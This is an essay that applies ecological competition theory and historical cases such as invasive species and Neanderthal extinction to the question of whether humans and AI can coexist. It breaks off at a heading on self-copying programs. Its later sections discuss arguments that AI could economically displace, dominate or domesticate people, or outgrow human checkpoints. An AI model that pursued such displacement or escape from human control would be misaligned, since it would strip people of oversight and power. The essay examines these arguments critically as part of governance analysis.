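# Whether Human and Machine Intelligences Can Coexist over Long Periods

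## When two populations can live on the same resources

Writers on AI governance and philosophy ask whether people and artificial intelligences, or several artificial intelligences with different aims, can share one environment for centuries or longer. They borrow much of their vocabulary from biology. Some expect a lasting mixture. Others expect that one party will eventually push out the rest, or that a single dominant agency, called a singleton, will decide who stays. Both views rest on assumptions about competition, which ecologists have studied for about a century. Laboratory experiments support the ecologists' equations in simple cases, but ecologists have long argued about why lakes and forests look so different from those cases.

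"Coexistence" can mean that both parties survive, that both do well, or that both keep some power over what happens to them. These don't always occur together. Chickens outnumber every other bird on Earth because people breed them, but few live well and none has any control over how it is treated. A well-kept pet lives comfortably but decides almost nothing. Ecological theory covers only survival, not fairness, welfare or shared power. "Coexistence" here therefore means that each population persists indefinitely and can recover when it becomes rare. The definition includes recovery because a population can be present for a very long time while it slowly dies out.

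### One tube, one food supply

A population's niche is the set of resources and conditions it needs, together with its effect on them. Competitive exclusion is the principle that two populations cannot both persist if the same resource limits them in the same way and the environment stays constant.

Wang and Liu (2019), in *Overcome Competitive Exclusion in Ecosystems*, explain the principle using two consumers that eat one resource. Each consumer multiplies faster when the resource is plentiful and dies at a fixed rate, so its population holds steady only at the resource density where births balance deaths. In their example, the first consumer breaks even at a density of 0.0006 and the second at 0.0005. The second keeps growing and eating until the density falls to 0.0005, where the first dies faster than it reproduces. Both could survive only if their break-even densities were exactly equal.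 In the 1960s the ecologists Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins extended the result to any number of resources, showing that in a steady state there cannot be more consumer species than resources.

The Moscow biologist G. F. Gause described the classic experiments in *The Struggle for Existence* (1934). He worked mostly with *Paramecium*, a single-celled freshwater organism that eats bacteria. His first attempts, in boiled oatmeal broth, gave contradictory results. In one broth, a single *Stylonychia*, another protozoan, took up as much room as 5.5 *Paramecium*. In a denser broth containing wild bacteria, *Paramecium* had the advantage and *Stylonychia* hardly affected it. Gause called this the "alchemical stage" of the research and began controlling every condition he could.

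In the improved design, each tube held 5 cubic centimetres of dilute salt solution with a measured dose of one kind of bacterium, which does not multiply in that solution. He put in 20 animals of one species, or 20 of each of two species. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge to sink the animals, then replaced the old liquid with fresh, which returned the food supply to the same level. Every other day he also rinsed away the remaining waste. He stirred each tube daily, took out a tenth of the liquid, counted the animals in it and threw the sample away. He ran 21 tubes this way for 25 days, and three of them held *Paramecium aurelia* together with the larger *Paramecium caudatum*.

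Both species grew for about eight days, until food ran short. *P. caudatum* then dwindled while *P. aurelia* took over its share. Gause repeated the experiment in a cleaner medium with fewer bacteria, measuring the populations by volume because the two animals differ so much in size. Grown alone, *P. aurelia* levelled off at 105 units and *P. caudatum* at 64. With twice the bacteria they reached 195 and 137, which is good evidence that food had limited their growth. In the mixed tubes, the two species had taken up the whole food supply by the fifth day, at about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and 25 of *P. caudatum*, and one species then began to displace the other. Gause reported that one species always drove out the other completely.

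Which species wins depends more on conditions than textbook accounts suggest. The bacterium in these tubes gave off waste that slowed *P. caudatum*. In further experiments without that bacterium, *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but tolerated waste less well. Either species could then have the advantage, depending on whether speed or tolerance mattered more.

Gause described the pair that did coexist in a second book, published in French in 1935. *The Principles of Biocoenology*, his review of this later work, describes a mixture of *Paramecium aurelia* and *P. bursaria* fed on bacteria and yeast. Both species could live anywhere in the tube, but *P. aurelia* made better use of the bacteria floating in the upper liquid, and *P. bursaria* made better use of the yeast that settled on the bottom. Each was the stronger competitor for part of the food, and after most disturbances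 the mixture returned to the same proportions. The textbook version, as in Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, pairs *P. bursaria* with *P. caudatum* instead and gives the same explanation.

That explanation may be incomplete. *P. bursaria* carries living green algae inside its cells, which experimenters can remove. *Ingredients for protist coexistence*, a later laboratory study, tested what the algae contribute by growing *P. bursaria* with two other bacteria-eaters. It coexisted with both competitors when it had its algae, but removing them led to exclusion. The competitors were not the ones used in 1935, so this result does not overturn the older account, but it suggests that a private source of sugar from the algae can matter as much as dividing the shared food.

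### The competition equations

The mathematician Vito Volterra and the theorist Alfred Lotka gave competition its standard form in the 1920s and early 1930s. For two populations of sizes N₁ and N₂:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

The left-hand side is how fast a population grows. The growth rate r is what each member would add per unit of time in an empty environment. The carrying capacity K is the size at which the population levels off when it lives alone. The fraction at the end is the share of places still vacant, which shrinks as either population grows. The competition coefficient α₁₂ is the number of members of population 1 that would take up the same room as one member of population 2. Gause tied this coefficient to the niche. α is zero if two species use quite different resources and close to one if they use the same resources about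 equally. It is large if one species is wasteful, so that each of its members eats or fouls what could have supported many of the other.

Suppose population 1 has a carrying capacity of 1,000 and population 2 has a carrying capacity of 800. Let α₁₂, the effect of population 2 on population 1, be 0.6, and let α₂₁, the effect of population 1 on population 2, be 0.5. If a few members of population 1 arrive when population 2 has settled at 800, the residents occupy 0.6 × 800 = 480 of the newcomers' 1,000 places. The remaining 520 places let the newcomers increase at 52% of their full rate. If population 1 has instead settled at 1,000, it occupies 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 of population 2's 800 places. The remaining 300 places let population 2 also increase from a few individuals, at 37.5% of its full rate.

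Two populations coexist if each can grow when it is rare and the other is at its usual abundance. This condition is called the invasion criterion. Competition then can't eliminate either population, because each recovers as it becomes scarce. In the example, the two settle where both brackets equal zero, so N₁ + 0.6N₂ = 1,000 and 0.5N₁ + N₂ = 800, which gives N₁ ≈ 743 and N₂ ≈ 429. Coexistence means only that both populations persist. Here both are smaller than they would be alone, and population 2 has lost nearly half its numbers.

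Now let the carrying capacity of population 1 rise, and leave everything else alone.

| Capacity of population 1 | Population 1 settles at | Population 2 settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 743 | 429 |
| 1,300 | 1,171 | 214 |
| 1,500 | 1,457 | 71 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |

At a capacity of 2,000, population 1 fills 0.5 × 2,000 = 1,000 of the places that population 2 could use. Only 800 exist, so population 2 shrinks to nothing. Individuals in both populations behave as they did before, with the same growth rates and the same effect on one another, but population 1 now limits its own growth less. *The Invasion Criterion* (Grainger, Levine and Gilbert, 2019) gives the general condition for coexistence, which is that competition within a species must be stronger than competition between species. In the original case, each additional member of population 1 uses up 1/1,000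 of its own population's room and 1/1,600 of its rival's. After the doubling, it uses up only 1/2,000 of its own population's room but still 1/1,600 of its rival's, so it crowds the other population more than its own.

Gause's *Paramecium* figures can be put into the same equations. From the amount of food each species needed, he calculated that one unit of *P. caudatum* ate as much as 1.64 units of *P. aurelia*, and that one unit of *P. aurelia* ate as much as 0.61 units of *P. caudatum*. A full population of *P. caudatum*, 64 units, therefore eats as much as 64 × 1.64 = 105 units of *P. aurelia*, which is a full population of that species. The reverse also holds, since 105 × 0.61 = 64. With these figures, the equations predict that neither species would grow or shrink when rare, so neither has an advantage. Gause attributed the actual result to his daily sampling. Removing a tenth of the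 animals each day made room for new growth, and *P. aurelia* filled more than its share of that room because it grew faster, at a rate of 1.12 a day against 0.79. So the outcome of the most famous case of exclusion in ecology depended on which species recovered faster from the experimenter's regular removals.

The invasion criterion ignores chance events, which can wipe out any small population. Adler (2020), in *Technical Comment on Pande et al. (2020)*, accepts other ecologists' objection that the expected time to extinction can become shorter even as growth when rare becomes faster. But he replies that persistence time increases rapidly with the size of the system only where growth when rare is positive, so one should still look first for whatever makes it positive. The criterion is also harder to apply to three or more species, because removing one may cause a second to collapse, leaving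 no "usual abundance" of the others to test against.

### Why lakes and forests hold so many species

The principle seems to fail almost everywhere outside the laboratory. The best-known example is the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson's "paradox of the plankton". Many species of microscopic algae live together in open water, although they all depend on light and the same few dissolved nutrients. Soil is an even more extreme case, and Wang and Liu cite counts of 2,000 to 18,000 distinct microbial genomes in a single gram. Either these species divide up their environment more finely than observers can detect, or some condition in the principle does not hold.

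David Tilman's experiments of the 1970s support the idea of a finer division. He grew two freshwater algae, *Asterionella* and *Cyclotella*, which both need phosphate and silicate. For each species and nutrient he measured the break-even level, which ecologists now write as R*. This is the concentration of the nutrient that remains when the species grows alone. *Asterionella* could get by on less phosphate and *Cyclotella* on less silicate, so *Asterionella* won when phosphate was scarce for both, and *Cyclotella* won when silicate was. At ratios in between, each species ran short of a different nutrient, and both persisted. This is consistent with the principle, since there were two limiting resources and two species. Measurements on each species alone were enough to predict the outcome of competition, and *Ingredients for protist coexistence* found the same kind of agreement between prediction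 and outcome for *P. bursaria* and its rivals.

Hutchinson's explanation for the plankton was that their environment does not stay constant. If the season changes before the stronger competitor has eliminated the others, another species gains the advantage and the competition starts again. A related mechanism requires a way to store the gains from good years. For example, two desert plants can share one supply of water if they do well in different years and each has seeds in the ground that survive its bad years.

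Change alone is not enough to save the weaker population, though. In *Coexistence and extinction in stochastic Lotka–Volterra systems with Volterra–Lyapunov stable interactions*, Ramirez Osorio (2026) proves an exact result for Lotka–Volterra populations under continual random shocks, provided the populations limit themselves strongly enough, as those in the example above do. One can find which populations last by subtracting half the variance of the shocks from each growth rate and then solving the ordinary equations without randomness. In the example, population 1 has a capacity of 2,000 and excludes population 2 when there are no shocks. Shocks help population 2 if they fall mainly on population 1. If they fall almost entirely on population 1 and cut its long-run growth rate by more than a fifth, its average size drops below 1,600 and population 2 can return. If they cut both growth rates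 by the same fraction, both effective capacities shrink together and population 2 still dies out.

A predator can keep one population from displacing another that lives on the same resource. In continuous cultures of two bacteria that fed on the same sugar, one displaced the other at every flow rate the experimenters tried. When they added a protozoan that ate both bacteria, the two persisted together. The usual explanation is that a predator eats more of whichever species is more common, which holds down the one that would otherwise have won.

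Interference among consumers can also allow two species to coexist on one resource. Wang and Liu simulated two hunter species that eat the same prey and have death rates 8% apart. When only one hunter could chase a given animal, the species with the higher death rate died out. When two hunters of the same species could chase the same animal, both species settled at constant numbers. Two hunters occupied with one catch feed less well than two with a catch each, so a species becomes less efficient as it becomes more common. This is a model, not an observation, but it shows how much the classical proof depends on the assumption that consumers affect one another only through what they eat.

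Peter Chesson grouped these cases into one scheme in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (2000). Some mechanisms are stabilising, which means they make a species suffer more from its own kind than from its rivals, so it does better when rare. Others are equalising, which means they reduce the gap in overall competitive ability, known to ecologists as the fitness difference. Separate foods, a predator that favours the more common species, and years that are bad for one species but not the other can all be stabilising. Coexistence requires the stabilising effect to outweigh any remaining fitness difference.

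For the two equations above, this becomes a single inequality. The niche overlap, ρ, is the square root of α₁₂ × α₂₁, and the fitness ratio is (K₁/K₂) multiplied by the square root of α₂₁/α₁₂. The populations coexist if the fitness ratio lies between ρ and 1/ρ. In the worked example ρ is 0.55, so the ratio must lie between 0.55 and 1.83, and it is 1.14. Doubling the capacity of population 1 doubles the ratio to 2.28, which is outside the range. For the two *Paramecium* species that competed for the same bacteria, ρ is 1, so the range narrows to a single value and a species with any fitness advantage excludes the other.

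Both quantities in the scheme depend on the same two competition coefficients, so a change in diet that reduces the overlap will often shift the fitness ratio as well, and one cannot always say which of the two caused the outcome. But the scheme does distinguish stable coexistence from a case that is easily mistaken for it. If two populations are almost equal in fitness and nothing stabilises them, they may live side by side for a very long time, but neither recovers when it becomes rare, and their numbers drift at random until one reaches zero. *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* calls this unstable coexistence and describes its mark as a slow decay of diversity. An observer who watched for only a few generations could not tell it from stable coexistence, which makes claims about coexistence over centuries hard to support.

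### When the first to arrive wins

In the cases so far, either both populations could grow when rare or only one could. It is also possible that neither can. This happens if the capacities stay at 1,000 and 800 but α₁₂ rises to 1.5 and α₂₁ to 1.2, so that each population harms the other more than itself. An established population 2 then takes up 1.5 × 800 = 1,200 places, more than population 1's capacity of 1,000. An established population 1 takes up 1.2 × 1,000 = 1,200 places, more than population 2's capacity of 800. Whichever population is established first keeps the other out, which ecologists call a priority effect.

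This version still has a balance point, at 250 and 500, but it is unstable, and a small change in either population is enough to upset it. If the two growth rates are equal, population 2 wins if it starts with more than twice as many members as population 1, and loses if it starts with less than twice as many. The winner may have no competitive advantage other than its head start. Priority effects are likely where populations poison, attack or shut out one another, because a rival can then harm a population more than its own crowding does.

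Gause found that the starting mixture could also affect the outcome for the pair he had shown to coexist. *P. aurelia* and *P. bursaria* returned to their stable proportions from most starting mixtures, but from some they settled at different proportions, apparently because *P. aurelia* was sensitive to waste that had built up in the water. He compared this with observations of glass plates hung in lakes, where certain species settle easily in a young community but can hardly enter an older one.

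In another experiment he put nine species of protozoa into tubes whose acidity differed in small steps, adding phosphate to make the water more acid. On the sixth day the communities varied gradually with acidity. By the sixteenth there were only two kinds of community, one in the tubes without phosphate and the other in all the tubes with it. The phosphate had weakened a species called *Holosticha*, and *P. bursaria* took its place and then crowded out a third species. Without phosphate *Holosticha* survived and *P. bursaria* never became established. A small difference in conditions had determined which species could establish itself, and later competition made the communities differ more.

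### What would have to be settled for AI

These equations apply to anything, living or not, that has members, adds members in proportion to those it already has, and runs short of something. People therefore apply them to artificial intelligence, but this tends to go wrong because K and α have no values until we define what counts as a member, how members are added, and what is scarce.

Even with yeast, Gause had to work out how to measure the populations and what limited their growth. He measured two competing yeasts by volume rather than by number of cells, because about three and a half cells of one species fill the volume of a single cell of the other. In nearly airless tubes, the yeast stopped growing while there was still plenty of sugar, because the alcohol it produced was killing the young buds. Tracking the sugar would therefore have given a wrong account of the competition. Once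 he knew alcohol was the limit, he could estimate a competition coefficient from chemistry alone. The slower yeast made about 2.2 times as much alcohol per unit of volume as its rival, but the growth curves implied that it did 3.15 times the harm, so some other waste product was probably involved as well. With a little air in the tubes, the two methods agreed on a coefficient of 1.25.

It is unclear what counts as one member of an AI population. One set of trained weights can run as thousands of simultaneous copies, so the individual could be the running copy, the file of weights, the line of successive models that a company trains, or the company with all its machines. The choice matters because a tenfold rise in running copies may mean a tenfold rise in computing power, or the same computing power divided into smaller pieces.

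The term rN in the equations assumes that existing members make new ones, which is harder to apply to machines. Copying a model's weights is quick and exact, but the copy does nothing until it runs on a processor. If a company adds servers because customers are paying, the population's growth depends on revenue and the company's decisions, and r has no clear meaning. If a system can obtain computing power and start its own copies, r means roughly what it means for yeast. Training a successor is a third case, because the new model may share data, code or weights with the old one but have different needs and abilities.

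Applying the worked example to people and AI also requires identifying which resource sets the limit of 800 and measuring how much of it each additional machine takes. For AI systems, the limiting resource could be chips, electricity, money, or the permission of the people who run the data centres. For people and machines together, the obvious candidates are land and energy. The strength of competition can change with conditions even if the limiting factor stays the same. When air got into the yeast tubes, alcohol still set the limit, but the slower yeast's effect on its rival fell from about 3 to 1.25. It is also doubtful that people have a simple carrying capacity at all, since birth rates have fallen furthest in rich countries where food is plentiful.

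## Superior competitors in nature: the joined Americas, island invaders and the Neanderthals

Nobody has measured how strongly people and machines would compete, so many writers argue from past cases in which a more capable species met a less capable one. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999). He wrote that biological species "almost never survive" contact with superior competitors.

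Moravec's example was the land bridge between the Americas. By his account, the isthmus of Panama lay under the sea ten million years ago, and South America was a continent of marsupials, including pouched counterparts of rats, deer and tigers. When the isthmus rose, placental mammals, which nourish their young in the womb for much longer, came south from North America. Moravec wrote that they had slightly better metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems, and that they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials within a few thousand years.

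He thought robots could threaten people through economic competition, but he did not expect robots to hunt them. He argued that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid against one another for matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford the necessities of life. He added that real markets are not completely free, and that governments could tax the robots and support people in comfort, perhaps for a long time.

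The claim became widely known when Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, quoted it in *Wired* in April 2000. His essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could endanger humanity. Case (2000), in *Progress in Robotics*, found little in the history of AI to support Moravec's forecast, but agreed with him that robots would soon leave most workers unemployable. *Bill Joy's Fears*, a reply on a personal website, called the line about superior competitors "utterly wrong" and argued that robots might copy themselves but could not repair themselves.

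### The second species argument

AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* makes a related argument that starts from our own species. It argues that when people and other animals want the same land, people tend to get it because they are more cognitively capable. People would therefore lose control over the future if another "species" appeared with abilities superior to ours, and the argument holds that AI will be that species. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the gorilla problem, after gorillas, which are far stronger than people but live at our mercy. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the argument as an intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

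Its conclusion is about control rather than survival. The number of mountain gorillas has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand, but only because governments protect their forests and rangers guard the animals.

AI Impacts lists three objections to the argument that greater intelligence brings dominance. Elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them. The term "cognitive abilities" is too broad, since it includes arithmetic, and calculators are better at that than people without dominating them. And people may owe their position more to culture, meaning their ability to communicate and to store what they learn, than to individual intelligence. The last objection seems to me the strongest historically, but it offers little reassurance about AI, because software can store and share what it has learned more exactly than people can.

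Human dominance is also a single case, so it can't show which of our traits were responsible for it, or whether another dominant species would behave as we have. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on evolution and AI, warns that natural selection tends to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, and that we are tempted to project those traits onto machines with a different history. Moravec's claim covers many species, so we can check it.

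### What happened when the Americas joined

Biologists used to tell the story much as Moravec did. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) retold the biologist E. O. Wilson's version, in which each continent had its own shrews, weasels, cats, dogs and sabre-toothed predator until the land joined and the counterparts met. Today's animals seem to support this story. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, more than half of the mammal genera now living in South America descend from northern immigrants, while only 10% of North America's have southern ancestry.

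The exchange of animals between North and South America took millions of years. Ground sloths from the south had reached North America by about 9 million years ago, and a relative of the raccoon had reached South America by about 7.3 million years ago, long before there was a continuous land route. The isthmus closed around 3 million years ago or somewhat earlier, and the main waves of migration began about 2.7 million years ago. *The Great American Biotic Interchange revisited* links these waves to the ice ages, when sea levels fell and the route became easier. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* also treats climate as a trigger, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the newcomers from those of the changing climate.

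Moravec also misidentified the animals. Many of South America's native mammals were placentals, including its hoofed animals, sloths, armadillos, monkeys and relatives of the guinea pig. The marsupials included the opossums. More than a hundred opossum species still exist, and one has spread as far north as Canada.

The best candidates for his account are the sparassodonts, a group of predators closely related to marsupials. They included fox-like and sabre-toothed forms, and palaeontologists long thought that competition from northern carnivores had driven them out. The dates allow some overlap, since northern carnivores first arrived between 9 and 3 million years ago, when sparassodonts were already dying out faster. But *No evidence for niche competition in the extinction of the South American saber-tooth species* reports no support for this account for the sabre-tooth. The last known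 fossils of the southern sabre-tooth are about 3 million years old, and sabre-toothed cats appear in South America only much later. A popular article on WordDisk says that the supposed competitors probably never met. It puts more weight on a cooling climate, which seems to have hit South American mammals especially hard around 5 million years ago.

The native hoofed mammals had also declined before the main migrations, but some lasted much longer. The rhinoceros-sized *Toxodon* and the long-necked *Macrauchenia* lived alongside northern immigrants for more than two million years. They died out near the end of the last ice age, as did South America's horses and elephant relatives, which had come from the north. People had arrived by then, and the climate was changing again.

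South American mammals did suffer more extinctions during the interchange, and new predators or competitors may still explain part of that. The losses also left fewer southern species to travel north, which helps explain the lopsided result. The fossil record is too patchy to show how much each cause contributed. Carrillo, Forasiepi and colleagues (2015), in *Neotropical mammal diversity and the Great American Biotic Interchange*, found that tropical and temperate South America had different sets of mammals before the migrations, and warned that most of the evidence comes from higher latitudes and younger rocks. We therefore know least about the tropical regions nearest the isthmus.

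The figure of "more than half" is also a poor measure of displacement, because much of it reflects immigrants that evolved into many new species after they arrived, especially a group of mice and rats that now has several hundred species. Newcomers can make up much of a continent's fauna without removing an equal number of residents.

Placentals didn't always win, either. Fossils suggest that early placentals lived in Australia at least 55 million years ago, though experts disagree about the main specimen, a single tooth. According to PBS's *Bone Diggers*, they didn't last there, and marsupials took over the continent. If "superior" only means "the side that survived", then Moravec's rule is true by definition and can't predict which side will survive.

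### Snakes, squirrels and weeds

Species that people have moved around the world give better evidence, because biologists could watch what happened. The brown treesnake reached Guam soon after the Second World War, probably in military cargo. By the 1980s, ten of the island's twelve native forest bird species had gone, by the usual count. The biologist Julie Savidge found that the birds had disappeared from each district as the snake spread into it. Where the birds were gone, snakes soon took the quail she put out as bait. She also checked disease and pesticides, and neither fitted the pattern.

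A predator that lives on one kind of prey usually starves before it catches the last one. But the treesnake also eats lizards and small mammals, which kept it common while the birds became rare, so predation on the birds did not ease. The Guam rail and the Guam kingfisher survived only because people caught some of the last birds and bred them in captivity. The snake could climb to nests at night, and the birds had no experience of such a predator. It was not superior to them in general, and certainly not in intelligence.

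Grey squirrels in Britain come closer to what Moravec described. Landowners began releasing this North American species there in 1876. Britain now has roughly 2.7 million greys and fewer than 300,000 native red squirrels, most of which live in Scotland. Greys digest acorns better than reds do, and they raid the stores that reds have buried. They also carry squirrelpox, a virus that rarely harms them but usually kills a red squirrel within weeks.

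Tompkins, White and Boots (2003) modelled the replacement of red squirrels by grey squirrels in Norfolk. They found that competition alone was too slow to match the recorded decline, but the model fitted when they added the squirrelpox virus. Rushton and colleagues (2006) estimated that reds declined 17 to 25 times faster where the local greys carried the virus. Greys have also replaced reds in parts of Italy without squirrelpox, so competition alone can be enough, given enough time.

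Pine martens, native predators related to weasels, are now returning to parts of Ireland and Scotland, and where they do, grey squirrels decline and red squirrels recover. One likely reason is that reds have lived alongside martens for thousands of years and are more wary of them. The grey squirrel is therefore the superior competitor in woods without martens, but may not be elsewhere.

Introduced plants have done much less damage to native plants than introduced predators have done to birds. In New Zealand, about 2,000 introduced plants grow wild beside a similar number of native species, and botanists know of only a few native extinctions. Sax and Gaines (2008), in *Species invasions and extinction*, found the same pattern on other islands, where the number of plant species has roughly doubled because many arrived and few disappeared. They could not rule out that many native plants are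 already in a slow decline that will end in extinction, because plants can live a long time and most of these introductions are less than two centuries old.

Researchers disagree about how often introduced species cause extinctions. Gurevitch and Padilla (2004) argued that the evidence against them was weak, because introduced species usually arrive together with farming, logging and hunting, and few records identify them in particular as the cause. Clavero and García-Berthou (2005) replied that the causes were known for 170 extinct animal species, and that introduced species had contributed to 91 of those extinctions. That share, a little over half, excludes the 510 extinct species for which the records gave no cause.

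Researchers agree more about how the damage happens. Davis (2003) reviewed the evidence and found few signs that competition had driven resident species extinct, whereas predators and diseases had done so repeatedly. Doherty and colleagues (2016) linked introduced mammalian predators, chiefly cats and rats, to 142 extinctions of birds, mammals and reptiles. Most of those happened on islands, where the resident species had nowhere else to go.

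### Another kind of human

The Neanderthals come closest to a case in which both sides could plan, talk and make tools. They lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years. Higham and colleagues (2014) dated their disappearance to about 40,000 years ago and estimated that they overlapped with modern humans in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years. Modern human bones later found in Germany are more than 45,000 years old, which makes the overlap longer. In any one valley, the overlap may have been short, or the two groups may never have met.

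Modern humans and Neanderthals must have met somewhere, because people with ancestry from outside Africa get about 1 to 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Different people carry different pieces, which together cover a substantial part of the Neanderthal genome. These genes have outlasted the Neanderthal population, which did not persist in the sense used here.

Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016) added culture to the Lotka–Volterra equations in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*. Each population has a culture level, which represents its tools and know-how. A larger population sustains a higher level, and a higher level lets the same land support more people. Through this feedback, a small group of newcomers with a higher culture level can grow, widen its cultural lead and exclude a larger resident population.

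In the earlier example of a priority effect, 800 residents took up 1,200 places and kept out a newcomer with a capacity of 1,000. If better tools raised the newcomer's capacity above 1,200, a small group of newcomers could grow in number and would go on to exclude the residents. In the published model, exclusion is more likely when populations grow faster than culture changes, or when the gap in culture also makes competition more one-sided. A difference in starting culture can be enough for the newcomers to win, even if their brains are no better and the two species learn equally well.

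This shows that competition could have produced the result, but it is weaker evidence that it did. Archaeologists can't measure the culture levels or the competition coefficients, and other models produce the same result without either species being superior. Kolodny and Feldman (2017) gave neither species an advantage and let their numbers change at random, with occasional migrants from a much larger population in Africa. Modern humans still replaced Neanderthals in almost every run, because more people could arrive from Africa after a local group died out, while Neanderthals had no outside population to replenish them.

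Vaesen and colleagues (2019) simulated Neanderthal populations of 50 to 5,000 people with no modern humans present. The simulations included inbreeding, random variation in births and deaths, and the difficulty of finding a mate when people are few. Inbreeding alone drove only the smallest populations extinct, but all the factors together could eliminate even the largest within 10,000 years. DNA from one Neanderthal woman from Siberia provides independent evidence of inbreeding, since it shows that her parents were about as closely related as half-siblings.

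These explanations can be combined, since newcomers who took the best hunting grounds would have made Neanderthal groups smaller and more isolated. Timmermann (2020) simulated climate, food and both populations, and could reproduce the timing of the Neanderthals' extinction only by making modern humans better at exploiting scarce food. This favours the competition explanation, but the result depends on rough estimates of population and food supply tens of thousands of years ago.

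Modern humans did not win a quick victory over the Neanderthals at first contact. They lived in the Levant about 100,000 years ago, and Neanderthals occupied the same region afterwards. Several of the earliest modern human groups in Europe also died out, leaving few or no descendants among people today. For tens of thousands of years, an observer would have had little reason to call either species the superior competitor.

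### Rivals that leave one another alone

Most species do not eliminate most others, and the legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez bases an argument about AI on this fact. He accepts that a powerful AI might have goals that conflict with ours, but argues that it would still probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us.

Each outcome has examples in nature. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves walk among their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away. The wolves catch more rodents near the herd. People and jellyfish can hurt each other, but a swimmer finds it easier to move away than to fight. People ignore plankton. Conflict also tends to become more harmful as it goes on, because a desperate opponent can do damage out of proportion to its size.

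Brennan-Marquez then considers the reply that AI would be so much more capable that these examples don't apply. Greater capability, he says, would make it easier to eliminate people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. Capability alone therefore gives no reason to expect a worse mixture of outcomes than we already see in nature.

I think this argument relies on the wrong cases. Plankton vastly outnumber the mammals people have dealt with, but they rarely compete with people for the same resources. The relevant cases are species that needed land people wanted, and many of these did badly. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, lost its forests and pastures to farmers and hunters and died out in 1627. Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that indifference has destroyed many rainforest species. This makes indifference a poor guide to safety, which depends on how much the indifferent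 party takes.

Greater capability also need not make every option easier to the same degree. People protect bees because they have no cheap substitute for pollination. If they invented one, the bees would lose that protection, even if people were no more hostile to them. A more capable AI might likewise find more uses for people, or fewer. His point about retaliation is stronger, since people can notice a threat, organise against it and cut off its supplies, which the birds of Guam could not do.

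Brennan-Marquez also allows that cooperation might look like domestication, with AI keeping people somewhat as people keep cats. People would survive but, like chickens and pets, would have little say in how they lived.

### Whether dependence protects people

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine *Noema* in 2023, challenge the precedent more directly by denying that intelligence decides which species survive. In the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of land plants changed the atmosphere and probably helped to cause a mass extinction. Many of the animals that died were presumably more intelligent than plants. The examples of the treesnake and the rats that emptied many islands of birds also support this point.

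They say that one species ends another in three ways: by competing for resources, by hunting, or by changing the climate or habitat. They argue that AI at the time of writing could do none of these on its own. People supply its electricity, raw materials, chips and networks. It has no body to hunt with, and people decide how many data centres to build. A superintelligent system would presumably see that it depends on people and try to preserve them, much as we have reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen.

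That dependence would end only if machines ran everything from mining and shipping to power stations and chip factories. Richards and colleagues expected this to take a long time because robots were improving more slowly than software. They regarded each large step, as well as autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, as a checkpoint at which people could intervene.

A published reply accepts that AI depends on people but calls this dependence temporary. Countries seeking economic and military advantages over one another have reasons to give AI more and more control over infrastructure, and whether this takes 15 years or 150 makes little difference in the end. The reply also concedes that intelligence has seldom decided extinctions over the history of life, but says that the last 100,000 years are different. Rhinoceroses are far stronger than people, yet people have brought them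 close to extinction with tools, vehicles and trade, mostly without ill will.

The two sides disagree more about politics than about biology. Both accept that AI needs people now and might not need them later. A checkpoint helps only if people can recognise it and are willing to stop there, and Richards and colleagues focus more on showing that checkpoints exist than on explaining why competing firms and governments would respect them. The reply moves quickly from the claim that AI could do without people to the claim that it would remove them. Mutual dependence between two species also doesn't guarantee good treatment, since farmers depend on their cattle and still slaughter them.

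### A newcomer that people build

Some lessons from nature do apply to AI. A newcomer can do great harm without being hostile or more intelligent in general. It is most dangerous when something other than its victims sustains it, as lizards sustained the treesnake and Africa kept supplying modern humans. Similarly, an AI industry that sold mainly to other AI-run firms would not shrink when people became too poor to buy from it, and this is the condition under which Moravec's price mechanism could work. As long as the industry's income comes from human customers, making them poorer also slows its growth.

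The comparison fails on origins, because people design and own AI systems, whereas red squirrels did not create grey squirrels or control how they lived. People also decide what AI systems are trained to do, how many copies run and whether the power stays on. Moravec himself stressed this difference. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he expected people to keep the vote, deny it to robots, and live on taxes from robot companies. The companies would have laws built into their software, including a duty to act together against any company that broke them, and antitrust rules would split up those that grew too large. He thought that a machine, unlike a human slave, could be built to enjoy serving.

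On this view, people's survival depends more on institutions than on which side competes better. Each safeguard needs people who can still enforce it. Moravec expected the companies to understand human psychology well enough to steer their customers as adults steer toddlers, but he does not explain why they could not steer voters the same way.

Ownership of AI systems also divides people. The owners could compete with everyone else for land and energy, and the machines would be part of their advantage, as better tools were for the newcomers in the Neanderthal model. The cases of snakes, squirrels and South American mammals offer no parallel, because none of the residents shared in the newcomers' success.

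Ownership can also lapse. Elon University records another of Moravec's predictions, in which a company goes bankrupt and leaves its robot research station running in space with nobody in charge. He called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". The station would resemble a feral animal more than a domesticated one, and comparisons with invasive species would fit it much better than they fit a system whose owner still pays for its electricity.

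## Self-copying programs in a shared computer memory

Moravec's abandoned station is imaginary, but researchers have been running colonies of self-copying software that nobody steers for more than thirty years. These colonies avoid some of the problems of the natural cases because the experimenters know exactly what counts as one member, how it multiplies and what is scarce. They can also stop evolution or rerun a contest with one thing changed, which is impossible in a natural case such as that of the Neanderthals.

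### How Tierra works

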